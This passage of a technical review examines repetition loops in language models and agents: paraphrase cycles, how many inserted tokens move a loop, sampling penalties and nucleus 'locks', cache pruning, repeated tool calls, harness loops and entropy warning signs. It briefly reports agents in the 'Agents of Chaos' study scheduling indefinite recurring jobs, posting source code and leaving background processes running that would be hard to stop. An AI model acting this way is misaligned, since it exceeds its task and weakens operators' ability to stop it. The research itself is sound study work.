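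Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. Over the rounds, the models became more confident in each new version, and the previous version became easier to predict from the new one, until both directions were about equally predictable. Other reversible tasks behaved similarly, with a τ of 0.86 for polishing a text and 0.87 for translating it back and forth.

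The cycle was hard to disturb. It persisted when the researchers picked one of four differently worded prompts at random each round, and when they alternated between four models from three developers. A higher temperature made the versions differ more, but the alternation continued until the text turned into nonsense. A prompt demanding more varied grammar lowered τ from 0.80 to 0.67. When the researchers edited 5% of the text after every round, replacing words with synonyms lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

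This comes close to an attractor in the strict sense, because the process returns to the cycle after small disturbances. But all of these prompts asked for a paraphrase, and none told the model to stop or do something else. The cycle's persistence therefore shows that it doesn't depend on the wording of the task, but not that a model would ignore a different task. When the researchers changed the update rule by also supplying the previous version and requiring the new one to differ from both, the two-step cycle became impossible and the texts settled into a three-step cycle instead. A correction message that forbids one repetition could similarly lead to another loop.

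### How much text it takes to move a loop

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, borrowed a method from pharmacology and varied the dose, which here is the number of tokens inserted into a running loop. The experiments ran GPT-4o-mini on its own output, usually for 30 steps at a temperature of 0.8, and inserted the text at step 15. The set-up separates the model from the harness:

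Y_t ~ P(· | X_t), X_(t+1) = N(X_t, Y_t)

X_t is the context at step t, Y_t is the text the model writes, and N is the rule the harness uses to build the next context. Kaplanski compared three rules. The append rule adds the new text to the end of the old context. The replace rule makes the new text the entire context. The dialogue rule appends text from two speakers and labels their turns. In the standard set-up, the harness kept only the last 12,000 characters, about 3,000 tokens.

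To decide where a run was, Kaplanski converted the last 4,000 characters of its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their content and style, and sorted these embeddings into 12 clusters. The inserted text was either a late passage from a different run of the same type, an off-topic paragraph in the style of an encyclopedia, or random English words. Kaplanski calls the passages from other runs adversarial, though they contained no attacks or instructions.

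In the main experiment, the model continued a text (the append rule), with 200 runs for each dose of tokens inserted from another run. With 20 inserted tokens, 41.5% of runs ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run with the same starting text. The figure was 51% at 50 tokens and 67% at 400. The dose needed to move half the runs to a different cluster is therefore roughly 40 tokens, or about two sentences. This estimate has a wide uncertainty range (8.5 to 242 tokens), mainly because the starting texts came from only five families, which reacted very differently.

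Two undisturbed runs from the same start ended in different clusters 34.7% of the time because of random sampling alone. Subtracting this baseline leaves an effect of 7 percentage points at 20 tokens and 32 points at 400. Off-topic paragraphs and random words had little effect at any length.

A run can also end in a different cluster without the insertion having moved it there. Kaplanski therefore counted runs that changed cluster at the moment of insertion and were still in the new cluster at the end. At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster at once. Of these, 32 stayed in the new cluster, 13 went back to the old one and 24 moved on to a third. The rate of lasting escape by this strict count was 16%. The paper reports about 36% on a looser count that includes the runs that moved on, but its own counts give 56 of 200, or 28%. The detour to Depwire in the Repotoire answer was a similar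 brief departure.

Few runs stayed away, largely because of the harness. It limited the context to 12,000 characters, so the inserted text dropped out after 10 to 15 steps, and the run then tended to drift back. Kaplanski repeated the experiment with a limit so high that nothing dropped out, and also tried larger doses.

| Tokens inserted | Limited context: still in the new cluster | Full history: still in the new cluster | Full history: outside the old cluster |
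|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13% | 18% | 31% |
| 400 | 16% | 29% | 53% |
| 1,000 | not tested | 41% | 69% |
| 1,500 | not tested | 51% | 79% |
| 2,000 | not tested | 32% | 74% |
| 3,000 | not tested | 41% | 78% |

With the full history, it took about 400 tokens to move half the runs out of their old cluster for the rest of the experiment, and about 1,500 to keep half the runs in one particular new cluster. The drop at 2,000 tokens seems to depend on when one measures, since most of it disappeared after another 50 steps. Large doses of one passage repeated several times left 54% to 58% of runs outside the old cluster, compared with 74% to 79% for a mixture of passages.

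The figures for high doses need caution because an insertion of 1,500 tokens is about 6,000 characters long, which fills the entire stretch of text Kaplanski used to locate the run. Almost any run will therefore seem to have moved at that moment. Undisturbed runs may also leave their cluster between steps 14 and 29, and the percentages in the table don't account for this. The comparison between the two memory limits is more reliable than the absolute numbers because the same problems affect the results for both limits.

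This comparison is probably the most useful result for interruptions. A message may affect an agent for as long as it stays in the context, then lose its effect when the harness trims or summarises old text. Kaplanski similarly argues that a loop with a short memory is hard to hijack with a single insertion and equally hard to correct once it has gone wrong.

### Replaced contexts and conversations

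Under the replace rule, the model's output becomes the whole next context. In Kaplanski's first tests of insertions under this rule, the harness replaced that output with the inserted text, so the old state was gone before the model could respond. In loops where the model kept paraphrasing its text, or kept summarising and negating it, 90% to 98% of runs ended in a different cluster, but this doesn't show that the model left the loop in response to the insertion. Kaplanski therefore ran a second version in which the model saw the insertion during one step and the harness passed on only what the model wrote. The table shows how many runs ended in a different cluster, with 50 runs per figure.

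| Loop | 80 tokens, text enters the context | 80 tokens, text shown once | 200 tokens, text enters the context | 200 tokens, text shown once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text (append) | 54% | 40% | 70% | 36% |
| Paraphrase (replace) | 92% | 32% | 98% | 18% |
| Summarise and negate (replace) | 90% | 18% | 92% | 12% |

Replacing the context is thus a very effective way to move a loop, but it works because the harness discards the old text, so its success is little evidence of whether the model would respond to a message. When the insertion had to act through the model, the replace loops were the harder ones to move. This agrees with the paraphrasing experiments, where the process kept returning to the same two versions.

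Conversations were easier to disturb. Kaplanski had the model play both a curious user and a helpful assistant talking to each other, and inserting 20 tokens of off-topic text changed the final cluster in 70% of runs. Longer insertions did not change it more often, and 400 tokens changed it in 58%. An 80-token insertion changed the final cluster in 78% of conversations at step 15 and in 52% at step 25, so the conversations may settle with time, although runs with the later insertion also had fewer steps left in which to drift. Much of the 70% could be drift, because the floor of about 35% comes from loops that continue a text, and conversations may vary more.

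In a conversation between two different models, each one disturbs the other at every turn. This makes the debates run by Ko and Geiping a test of sustained pressure, where Kaplanski tested a single push. They first located the characteristic style of each of seven models, the one it settles into with its own copy, as a region of embedding space. These regions were separate for every model, including when they removed the roles of supporter and opponent, and repeated runs of selected models led back to similar regions. They then paired different models and measured how far each one moved towards its partner:

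α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

Here s_A and s_B are the embeddings of the last turns that models A and B write when each talks to its own copy, and m is the embedding of A's last turn when it talks to B. A value of 0 means A's ending did not move towards B's usual ending, and 1 means it moved all the way. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least (0.27) and GPT-4.1 nano moved most (0.67). The distance between the two models' endings shrank by 24% on average. For GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano it shrank by 68%, while for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash it grew slightly.

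Some of the measured movement would appear even if the models had no influence on each other. The movement and the line towards the partner both start from the same ending, s_A, so if s_A happens to be unusual, an ordinary ending will look like a step towards B. The change in observable habits is better evidence of influence. Claude Haiku comments on the conversation itself far more than the other models do, and its partners began to do so as well. Opinions varied in how they changed: GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes ended up supporting it, while Grok kept its position. Twenty turns of pressure from a partner changed how most models talked but rarely eliminated the differences between them.

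Some conversations between copies of a model continue past what looks like an end. Both sides say goodbye, thank each other and say goodbye again in slightly different words until they reach the experiment's turn limit. The usual set-up explains much of this apparent inability to stop. The harness passes every message, including a farewell, to the other side and requests a reply. Each model ends its own output with an end token but has no way to end the conversation, just as Ash had no way to mute itself after announcing that it was done. Testing whether the models could stop would require giving them a tool for closing the conversation and seeing whether they used it.

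### Is a stable style a trap?

Arguably, most of these experiments don't show anything being trapped, because a model can keep returning to the same style and still be able to stop. That seems right for the debates. The regions that Ko and Geiping found are broad and contain arguments on twenty different topics, and the models within each region share a manner of speaking. Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like". They also paired the models from the first turn, so they did not test whether a conversation that has already settled can be moved.

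The objection also applies to much of the dose-response study. Kaplanski had another model describe the clusters in the loops that continue a text, and the clusters turned out to be registers such as sentimental narrative or policy analysis. A second clustering method, which looks for dense regions, found only one or two where the standard method had found 12 clusters. Many of the "escapes" may therefore be movements within one large basin. Kaplanski set four criteria for an attractor-like loop, including that the final cluster be predictable and that the run return to earlier positions more often than chance would explain. Under the stricter reading of the tests, the loops that continue, paraphrase, or summarise and negate a text met three of the four criteria, but the ordinary dialogues did not.

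The paraphrase cycles are harder to dismiss, because the wording comes back even after edits. In the loops of Hammouri and colleagues, every token comes back, and the model can't leave the loop without a disturbance. The verbatim loops of the previous section are close to this extreme, since the model gives the next repeated token a probability near 1. We therefore shouldn't treat evidence that a conversation has a stable style as evidence about such loops, or use the 40 tokens that moved half of Kaplanski's runs to estimate how long a stop message needs to be.

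None of the inserted texts asked the model to stop, either. A passage from another run competes with the existing context by offering text the model might continue, whereas an instruction relies on the model's training to follow instructions. A short instruction may therefore be more effective than 400 tokens of unrelated prose, or less effective if the loop has weakened the model's tendency to follow instructions.

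The distinction between brief and lasting escape carries over, and it affects stop and correction messages differently. If the harness ends the run at the first output without a tool call, a stop message has to work only once, because the agent has no later step in which to fall back into its loop. A correction message has to keep working for the rest of the run, even after the harness has trimmed it from the context. If the agent writes "I'll stop now" but adds another tool call to the same output, the run continues and the agent can fall back into its loop.

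## How temperature, penalties and cache changes affect loops

A looping model gives the next repeated token a high probability, but the software that draws the token can change this probability first. Most programs that run language models have settings for this, which developers can use without retraining the model. These settings can make loops rarer and shorter, but they do not necessarily make an agent more likely to follow a stop message, since a model can leave a loop and carry on with its task.

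### Temperature and nucleus sampling

If token i has the score x_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(x_i / T) / Σ_j exp(x_j / T)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and T is the temperature. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. A temperature below 1 widens the differences and a temperature above 1 narrows them.

Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, removes unlikely tokens before the draw, which prevents invented words like "umidauda". It keeps tokens from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a threshold π, often 0.9 or 0.95, then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

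Suppose the repeated token scores 12 and the only alternative scores 5.1, a gap of 6.9. At temperature T, the chance of repeating is p = 1/(1 + exp(−6.9/T)). If the loop is 20 tokens long with the same gap at every position, the chance of completing another copy is p^20. The last row of the table applies a repetition penalty of 1.2 (explained below) to the repeated token only, which lowers its score from 12 to 10.

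| Setting | Chance of repeating one token | Chance of completing a 20-token copy | Average number of further copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.99995 | 0.999 | about 950 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.9990 | 0.980 | 49 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.9900 | 0.819 | 4.5 |
| Temperature 1, penalty 1.2 | 0.9926 | 0.862 | 6.3 |

Small changes per token thus make a large difference over a whole loop. However, the last column assumes that the gap stays at 6.9, while in practice the gap widens as a loop continues. If the repeated token's score rises to 17.1, the gap is 12. The chance of completing a copy is then 0.993 at a temperature of 1.5 and 0.998 with the penalty, so under either setting the model is less likely to leave the loop during a copy than it was at a temperature of 1 at the start. A setting that ends a loop within a few copies early on may therefore have little effect once the loop has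 run for longer.

Chen and Wang requested structured output 360 times from each of two open models. Without nucleus sampling, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 reduced the number of outputs that looped until the length limit from 53 to 24 for Qwen3-4B and from 40 to 0 for Llama-3.1-8B. But Llama's answers also became less complete. The share containing at least nine tenths of the requested items was 53% with its recommended settings and 23% at a temperature of 1 without nucleus sampling. Pipis and colleagues regard a higher temperature as a stopgap, because it doesn't correct the model's learning errors.

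A higher temperature makes every alternative to the loop more likely, whether or not it stops the model. Suppose the end token scores 5.1 and a hundred other tokens score 1.1 each. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the chance of the end token from 0.1% to 0.9% per draw, but reduces its share of exits from the loop from 35% to 13%. The loop ends sooner, but more often because the model starts writing something else.

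### When nucleus sampling removes the exit

In every row of the table, the repeated token has a probability above 0.9. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 therefore removes the rival and raises the chance of repeating to 1, which Chen and Wang call a lock. They prove that, for thresholds above one half, a position locks if and only if the repeated token's probability reaches the threshold. So the earlier result that random sampling eventually ends every loop holds only if the software keeps all tokens.

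Locks were common in measurements on eleven models. With a nucleus sampling threshold of 0.9, half of the test sentences were locked at every position after 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model. Between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages were still locked during the last ten copies measured. No passages were locked without nucleus sampling.

The order of operations also matters. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, applies the temperature before removing tokens, so a high enough temperature (above 3.1 in the example) can bring the rival back. By default, the program llama.cpp removes tokens first, and no temperature can then restore them.

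A lock can also hide the effect of a stop message. Suppose a message lowers the repeated token's probability from 0.999 to 0.95 at every position. Without nucleus sampling, the chance of leaving the loop within one 20-token copy rises from 2% to 64%. With a nucleus sampling threshold of 0.9, that chance stays at zero. An observer would conclude that the message had no effect, although it made every alternative about fifty times more likely. Turning nucleus sampling off lets a weak effect reach the output without making the message any stronger.

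### Penalties on repeated tokens

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, introduced the repetition penalty, which divides the score of every token that has already appeared by a number θ:

p_i = exp(x_i / (T·I_i)) / Σ_j exp(x_j / (T·I_j))

Here I_i is θ if token i has already appeared and 1 otherwise. They recommend a θ of about 1.2 with greedy decoding.

This formula backfires on negative scores. Dividing −6 by 1.2 gives −5, which makes the repeated token more likely. Most current software therefore multiplies negative scores by θ and divides only positive ones. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026) shows that the penalty's strength still depends on where a model's scores lie relative to zero. Without a penalty, raising both scores in the example by 10 points changes nothing. With a penalty of 1.2 on the repeated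 token, the same increase lowers the chance of completing a copy from 0.862 to 0.461, while lowering both scores by 10 points raises it to 0.972. Training does not determine the zero point, so the same setting can have a much stronger effect on one model than on another.

Hollows tested this by decoding five models twice, once with 5 added to every score and once with 5 subtracted. At a θ of 1.3, between 58% and 96% of the tokens differed between the two runs. Applying the penalty to log probabilities solves this problem, but hardly affects a token that is almost certain. In the example, θ would have to be about 6,850 for the rival token to become more likely than the repeated one.

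Presence and frequency penalties subtract from the score instead, which makes the zero point irrelevant:

x_i′ = x_i − α·[c_i > 0] − β·c_i

Here c_i is the number of times token i has appeared, and the bracket is 1 if it has appeared at all and 0 otherwise. The presence penalty α stays the same throughout a loop, while the frequency penalty grows with every copy. With β = 0.1, a token that occurs once per cycle loses 5 points after 50 copies, which would reduce the gap in the example from 6.9 to 1.9. But llama.cpp by default counts only the last 64 tokens, so a token that occurs once in a 20-token cycle is counted at most four times, and its penalty stops growing at 0.4.

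In Chen and Wang's measurements with a nucleus threshold of 0.9, a presence penalty of 1 left at least 77% of the passages locked in a loop in ten of the eleven models. In the same ten models, a frequency penalty of 0.5 over 64 tokens left at least 56% locked. A frequency penalty over the full context left none locked by the end, but it also penalises repetition that the task requires. On Llama-3.1-8B, a frequency penalty of only 0.1 over 4,096 tokens reduced the average share of requested items that appeared in the output from 66% to 43%.

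### Rules against repeated sequences

Token penalties treat the hundredth comma in a table much like the hundredth copy of a sentence. Other methods work on sequences. A no-repeat n-gram rule forbids any token that would complete a sequence of n tokens already in the text. If n is 4, each word is one token, and the text contains "open the log file", the model can write "open the log" again but can't follow it with "file". This prevents long verbatim loops, but it also prevents legitimate copying. Weidmann and colleagues found that such a rule lowered Llama-3-70B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 92.1% to 81.2%.

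Their own method, DRY (short for "Don't Repeat Yourself"), is more gradual. For each candidate token, it finds the longest stretch at the end of the context that has occurred before and was followed by that token. If this stretch is n tokens long and n is at least L, DRY subtracts

λ·b^(n − L)

from the candidate's score. With the usual settings (λ = 0.8, b = 1.75, L = 2), the penalty is 0.8 for a match of two tokens, 7.5 for six and about 70 for ten. In the worked example, a match of six tokens would already put the repeated token below its rival. DRY does not penalise certain tokens, called sequence breakers, and does not extend matches across them. These are usually line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, which formatted text has to repeat. In tests on three small models, DRY reduced the share of tokens that extended a repeated sequence of at least four tokens from 12.4% to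 6.5%.

The breakers also limit DRY's effect on structured text. If the longest run without a breaker has g tokens, no match can be longer than g − 1. However long the loop lasts, the penalty cannot exceed 4.3 for g = 6 or 13.1 for g = 8. Chen and Wang tested this by inserting a colon after every g tokens in repeated passages. Of the passages that locked under nucleus sampling, 61% stayed locked under DRY at g = 6 and 0.2% at g = 8. They also let six models write freely with DRY on, and in all 199 loops that occurred, the runs without a breaker were seven tokens or shorter. Tool calls written in JSON contain many colons and quotation marks, so DRY may fail on the loops that matter most for agents.

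Chen and Wang propose counting copies as well. Their count term ignores breakers and grows with the number of times the same token has followed the same 24 tokens. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, 150 loops ran to the length limit with DRY alone, one with the count term alone, and none with both.

All of these methods target exact copies. Raschka, in an online explainer on repetition loops, notes that an n-gram rule can fail to stop a model from repeating the same idea in different words. There is some evidence that loops change from exact copies to near-copies. When Chen and Wang added the count term to DRY, the share of Qwen3-4B's outputs that had no exact loop but consisted mostly of near-duplicate lines rose from 8.9% to 12.2%, though the total share of repetitive outputs fell from 21.1% to 14.4%. An agent that keeps rewording the same failed search could also escape an exact-match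 penalty.

### Damage to code and tool calls

Code and tool calls must repeat names, brackets and field labels. Hollows had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write JSON objects for 200 real-world specifications. Without a penalty, 97% of the objects were valid. With a repetition penalty of 1.3, 23% were valid, and most of these had few required parts. In llama.cpp, with the default window of 64 tokens, 12% were valid, because the window contains mostly the brackets and quotation marks that the JSON requires next. A penalty of 1.1, the default in Ollama, left 95.5% of the objects valid but lowered the share of programming problems that the model solved from 59% to 47%.

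DRY protects formatting better but still interferes with copying. When Chen and Wang asked two models to repeat a text verbatim, DRY reduced the success rate from above 90% to about 10%. In ten other tasks, the models had to copy a fixed note into every record. Under DRY, they inserted extra spaces into the later copies, and every output scored zero. In a mathematics problem, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) and then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. If an agent miscopied a file path or an account number in this way, it would act on the wrong file or account.

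Estimates of how much DRY harms reasoning differ. Weidmann and colleagues found practically no loss on GSM8K with Llama-3-70B (92.1% without DRY and 92.0% with it). Chen and Wang found losses of 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on GSM8K and a harder set, MATH-500, with two much smaller models. They also let DRY look back 4,096 tokens instead of 1,024. Shortening this range recovered 5 of the 14.2 points, so model size and problem difficulty probably explain much of the rest. With the count term alone, accuracy was about the same as without any penalty.

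These drawbacks mainly concern people who run open models themselves. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) report in *LZ Penalty* that frontier chat models largely no longer need a repetition penalty, even with greedy decoding.

### Prompt tokens, end tokens and tool-call markers

Besides the end token, some chat models have a special token that marks the start of a tool call. An agent's context contains these tokens from every earlier step. Whether a penalty applies to them depends on which tokens the software counts.

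According to the documentation for vLLM, a program for serving models, its repetition penalty counts tokens in both the prompt and the generated text, while its presence and frequency penalties count only the generated text. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the repetition penalty also counts the prompt by default, but a change titled *Allow Exclusion of Input IDs from RepetitionPenaltyLogitsProcessor* added an option to exclude it.

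In vLLM, the frequency penalty doesn't count tokens in the prompt, which is where an agent's earlier steps are. It therefore resets to zero at every step and cannot build up against an action loop. The repetition penalty does count prompt tokens, so it penalizes the tokens in earlier tool calls, but it also penalizes the end tokens and markers that came with them.

Hollows derives when such a penalty changes which token greedy decoding picks. A previously used token with a positive score x loses to an unused token if its lead is smaller than x·(1 − 1/θ). On code written by StarCoder2-7B, this rule predicted almost perfectly which tokens changed. The rule should also apply to an end token that has appeared in the prompt. If the end token scores 14 and θ is 1.2, it must lead every unused token by more than about 2.3 points to be picked. Without that lead, an agent that has written its closing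 sentence might continue with new text.

Penalties could therefore make stop messages more or less effective. A penalty on the end token makes it harder for an agent to finish its output, while a penalty on the tool-call marker makes another call less likely. The second effect can end a run even if nobody has sent a stop message.

The evidence on finishing is mixed too. Chen and Wang tested Qwen3-4B on 24 tasks that rarely cause loops, and the DRY penalty raised the share of outputs without a finished answer from 24% to 38%. On prompts that often cause loops, it lowered this share from 38% to 32%. Breaking loops helps a model finish, but the penalty seems to delay outputs that were not looping.

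Some settings act on the end token directly. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* describes one that raises the end token's score exponentially after a chosen length. In the documentation's example, a strong increase makes GPT-2 stop mid-sentence. vLLM can instead block the end token until the output reaches a minimum length, or keep generating after the end token. None of these settings depends on whether the context contains a stop message.

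### Deleting the loop from the attention cache

Temperature and penalties change how the software chooses among the model's scores. LoopGuard, a method by Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, changes what the model can attend to when it computes them. To avoid processing the whole context again for every token, a model stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. This store is the key-value cache. For each new token, an attention head computes a query q and gives the earlier token i the weight

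a_i = exp(q·k_i / √d) / Σ_(j in S) exp(q·k_j / √d)

where k_i is the key of token i, d is the length of the keys, and S is the set of tokens in the cache. The head then averages the values using these weights. If the software deletes a token from the cache, the model can no longer attend to it, and the weights of the remaining tokens grow because they have to add up to 1.

LoopGuard monitors the last 256 tokens for three warning signs: few distinct tokens, text that compresses very well, and a long run of tokens that each had a probability above 0.9. If at least two signs are present and further checks confirm that the repetition persists, it deletes the repeated text from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, an evenly spaced sample of the older context, and some recent text that did not repeat, up to 1,024 tokens in all. If the loop soon returns, it keeps less of the recent text.

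The test set is called LoopBench but is unrelated to the benchmark by Duan and colleagues. In 300 of its prompts, the model has to list the people, places and organisations in a long news text as JSON. In another 200, it has to draft an interpretation of a story, correct it, expand it and start again. Xu and colleagues used greedy decoding and stopped every output at 2,500 tokens. They counted an output as a loop if it was highly repetitive and at least 2,480 tokens long.

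| Prompts and model | Loops with the full cache | Loops with LoopGuard |
|---|---|---|
| JSON lists, Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 1.3% |
| JSON lists, Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 1.7% |
| Repeated interpretation, Qwen3-1.7B | 93.5% | 2.7% |
| Repeated interpretation, Llama-3.2-1B | 94.7% | 2.3% |

On a set of ordinary questions about long texts, LoopGuard scored slightly higher than the full cache (53.6 against 50.5 out of 100), so it did no visible harm there. Pruning the cache continually, without waiting for signs of a loop, still left 80% of the outputs looping. A common method that keeps the tokens with the highest attention made loops slightly more frequent on the interpretation prompts, probably because looping models give their own repetitions the most attention. Because these experiments changed what the model could attend to, they support the attention explanation of loops better than the earlier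 correlations do.

The results come from two very small models, and Xu and colleagues did not report whether the JSON lists were correct. An output that ended early with a wrong list would still count as a success. The interpretation prompts also tell the model to keep going, and these instructions apparently come after the story, outside the first 32 tokens. LoopGuard may therefore have ended some of these loops by deleting most of the instruction that caused them.

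LoopGuard could plausibly make an agent more responsive to a stop message, because deleting repetitions gives the remaining text more weight, but Xu and colleagues did not test this. It could also make the agent less responsive. LoopGuard protects the first 32 tokens, but a stop message arrives in the middle of a run, so LoopGuard may keep only a few of its words. If "do not delete the files" lost its "not", the agent might delete them. A version for agents would have to protect stop messages as it protects the start of the prompt.

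## Repeated actions in tool-using agents

Sampling settings and cache changes act within a single output, but an action loop extends over many outputs. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that kept trying to read a file that did not exist. The harness already capped the number of steps, but the cap would have allowed many more attempts, so the developers added a check that catches identical calls within three repetitions.

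### How one failed call becomes a loop

Suppose an agent tries to open settings.json, and the tool returns the error "file not found". The harness appends the call and the error to the context and queries the model again. The task still requires the settings, and whatever led the model to choose that filename is still present. If the model tries the same name again, the context contains two identical calls, which make a third more likely, much as repeating a sentence makes another repetition more likely.

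An agent can also repeat a call that succeeds but makes no progress. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CodeGym, a benchmark that turns coding problems into tasks with tools. The agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid, using one tool to find an unvisited server and another to mark a server as visited. It ran the same search three times and got row 3, column 0 each time, because it had not marked that server. It marked the server later in the run, which ended the loop.

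*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) attributes this influence of earlier calls to imitation. Language models are good at learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, and during a long run they imitate their own earlier responses as if these were examples. In the same situation, an agent imitates itself more strongly when its context is longer.

Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because deleting a call from the context can make an agent more likely to repeat it. Chen, Singh and colleagues found this at 300 points in runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. At each point, they sampled the next action eight times with the most recent call and its result in the context, and eight times without them. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of the samples with the record and 48.8% of those without it. At 150 other points, all taken from loops, the figures were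 15.3% and 43.3%. Replacing the record with a one-line note about the call and its result reduced repetition almost as much as keeping it (to 17.6%), so the model evidently used the information.

These findings are compatible if the record of a call both shows the model that the call has already been made and gives it an example to imitate. The information probably matters more after one call, whereas the twentieth identical call adds only another example. This is a conjecture, because Xu and colleagues varied the number of copies in the context for sentences, but Chen and colleagues did not do so for calls.

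Compaction can therefore cause loops by removing records. Chen and colleagues count a step as looping if the agent made the same call earlier in the run and got exactly the same result. The loop rate is the share of runs with at least one such step. With its full history, Qwen3-8B had a loop rate of 29.0%. When the harness summarised the history at 4,096 tokens, the rate rose to 57.3%, and at 2,048 tokens it rose to 64.7%. With summaries that explicitly listed past actions, loop rates were still between 52.0% and 62.7%. In a quarter of the compacted runs, the agent repeated a call that still appeared word for word in its context.

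The harness can block a repeated call and return the earlier result. This saves a tool run but does not stop the model from proposing the call again. In 71.3% of tasks with such a blocker, Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8% without one. Some harnesses insert a reminder instead, as the one in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) does when the same action occurs twice in a row.

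### Loops that come from the harness

In the examples so far, the repetition comes from the model. A harness can also loop because its code keeps calling the model, even if every output is different. *When Agents Do Not Stop* calls this an infinite agentic loop, which is a path through the program that repeatedly triggers model calls, tool calls or handoffs between agents without an effective limit.

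In LiteRAG, an open-source project, a model writes a plan and the program tries to parse it. If parsing fails, the program discards the error and asks for another plan, with no limit on attempts. A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar flaw. If the model returns neither a tool call nor usable text, the program adds the request "Respond with a real output" and tries again. This loop also has no limit, and the context grows with every attempt.

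If a model obeyed a stop message by writing "I am stopping now", NVIDIA's assistant would accept the sentence as usable text and leave the loop. LiteRAG would presumably fail to parse it as a plan and call the model again, so the run would continue even though the model had obeyed.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* describes IAL-Scan, a scanner that Hou and colleagues built to find such flaws by analysing source code without running it. Agent frameworks express the same behaviour in different ways, so the scanner first translates the code into a common description of its loops, model calls, tool calls, stored data and limits. It then builds a graph whose arrows show which parts of the program can lead to which others. A group of parts that can all lead to one another is a possible loop.

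The scanner keeps a group if it contains resource-intensive operations or data that grows with each pass, and then checks for a limit that covers the whole path. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit. Capping an inner agent at ten turns does not count either if an outer loop can restart that agent indefinitely. GPT-5.5 then reviews the remaining cases and removes likely false alarms.

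Static analysis of 6,549 projects found 340 candidates. GPT-5.5's review left 74, and manual review confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects. The most common patterns were unlimited retries (17 cases), unlimited repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no turn limit (14).

In the confirmed cases, a loop could run without a limit, but users may not have experienced one. These cases affect at least 0.7% of the projects. The true share could be higher because nobody checked the full collection for flaws the scanner missed. The scanner also excludes loops that are visible only in the content of a run. If the harness had a step limit, the scanner would not report the agent that kept reading a missing file, however many steps the agent wasted.

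The nine-day exchange between Ash and Flux in *Agents of Chaos* also belongs mainly in this category, because neither the instruction to keep replying nor the harness specified when it should stop. The instruction came from a user who did not own the agents. Flux scheduled a recurring job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. The exchange used fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, so the cost might not have alerted anyone. Both agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model.

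In another experiment with the same agents, Flux saw its own Discord messages, mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code so that the two could compare. After about six minutes, it resolved the confusion and ended the conversation without help. Ash had correctly diagnosed the problem while watching but did not intervene.

Ash was similarly passive about the two background scripts it had launched to update and monitor a file. When the user asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash said this would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to stop later. It then offered to build a more scalable version and left the existing scripts running.

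### Falling entropy before a loop

If a loop comes from the model's choices, there may be signs of it before the first repeated action. Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, looked for such signs in agents that work through a command line. They measured action entropy, which is the entropy of the agent's next action instead of its next token. If the possible actions have probabilities p_1 to p_n, it is

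H = −Σ_i p_i·log p_i

Using natural logarithms, the entropy of a choice between two actions is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a 99% chance. An agent has too many possible commands to list, so the researchers calculated the entropy from the log-probabilities of the tokens.

In runs that ended in loops, action entropy drifted from its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began. Duan, Shieh and colleagues conclude that looping results from a gradual collapse. This agrees with the text loops described earlier, in which the content began to cycle before the wording did, but the warning period is much longer in agents.

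A single low value means little, since an agent can be rightly certain about an easy step. The researchers therefore compared the entropies in a sliding window of recent actions with those from runs without loops, using the Mann–Whitney U test. This test uses only the order of the values. If x_1 to x_m are the recent entropies and y_1 to y_n are the normal ones, one can count the pairs in which the recent value is lower:

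U = Σ_i Σ_j [x_i < y_j]

The bracket is 1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false, and one half for a tie. If both groups come from the same distribution, U averages about mn/2. Suppose the recent values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the normal values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The recent value is lower in eight of the nine pairs, compared with an average of 4.5 expected by chance. But with so few values, a result at least this high would occur by chance one time in ten, so a useful test needs a longer window.

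The result works well as a warning score, but it is not an exact false-alarm rate. The test assumes independent values, whereas successive actions in a run depend on one another. Repeating the test at every turn also makes a false alarm during the run more likely.

Duan, Shieh and colleagues then tried two ways to prevent loops. Adaptive temperature changes the sampling temperature during the run to make the actions more varied, and summarization condenses the agent's history. The loop rate here is the share of runs that fall into an action loop.

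| Model | No intervention | Adaptive temperature | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Adaptive temperature reduced loops by 40% in the larger model but by only 14% in the smaller one. If excessive certainty were the only cause, one would expect larger reductions. The researchers also conclude that looping depends on both sampling and how the agent represents its situation. They prefer summarization for strong models because it preserves accuracy better. Both models are small by current standards, and it is unclear whether the same warning signs appear in frontier models.

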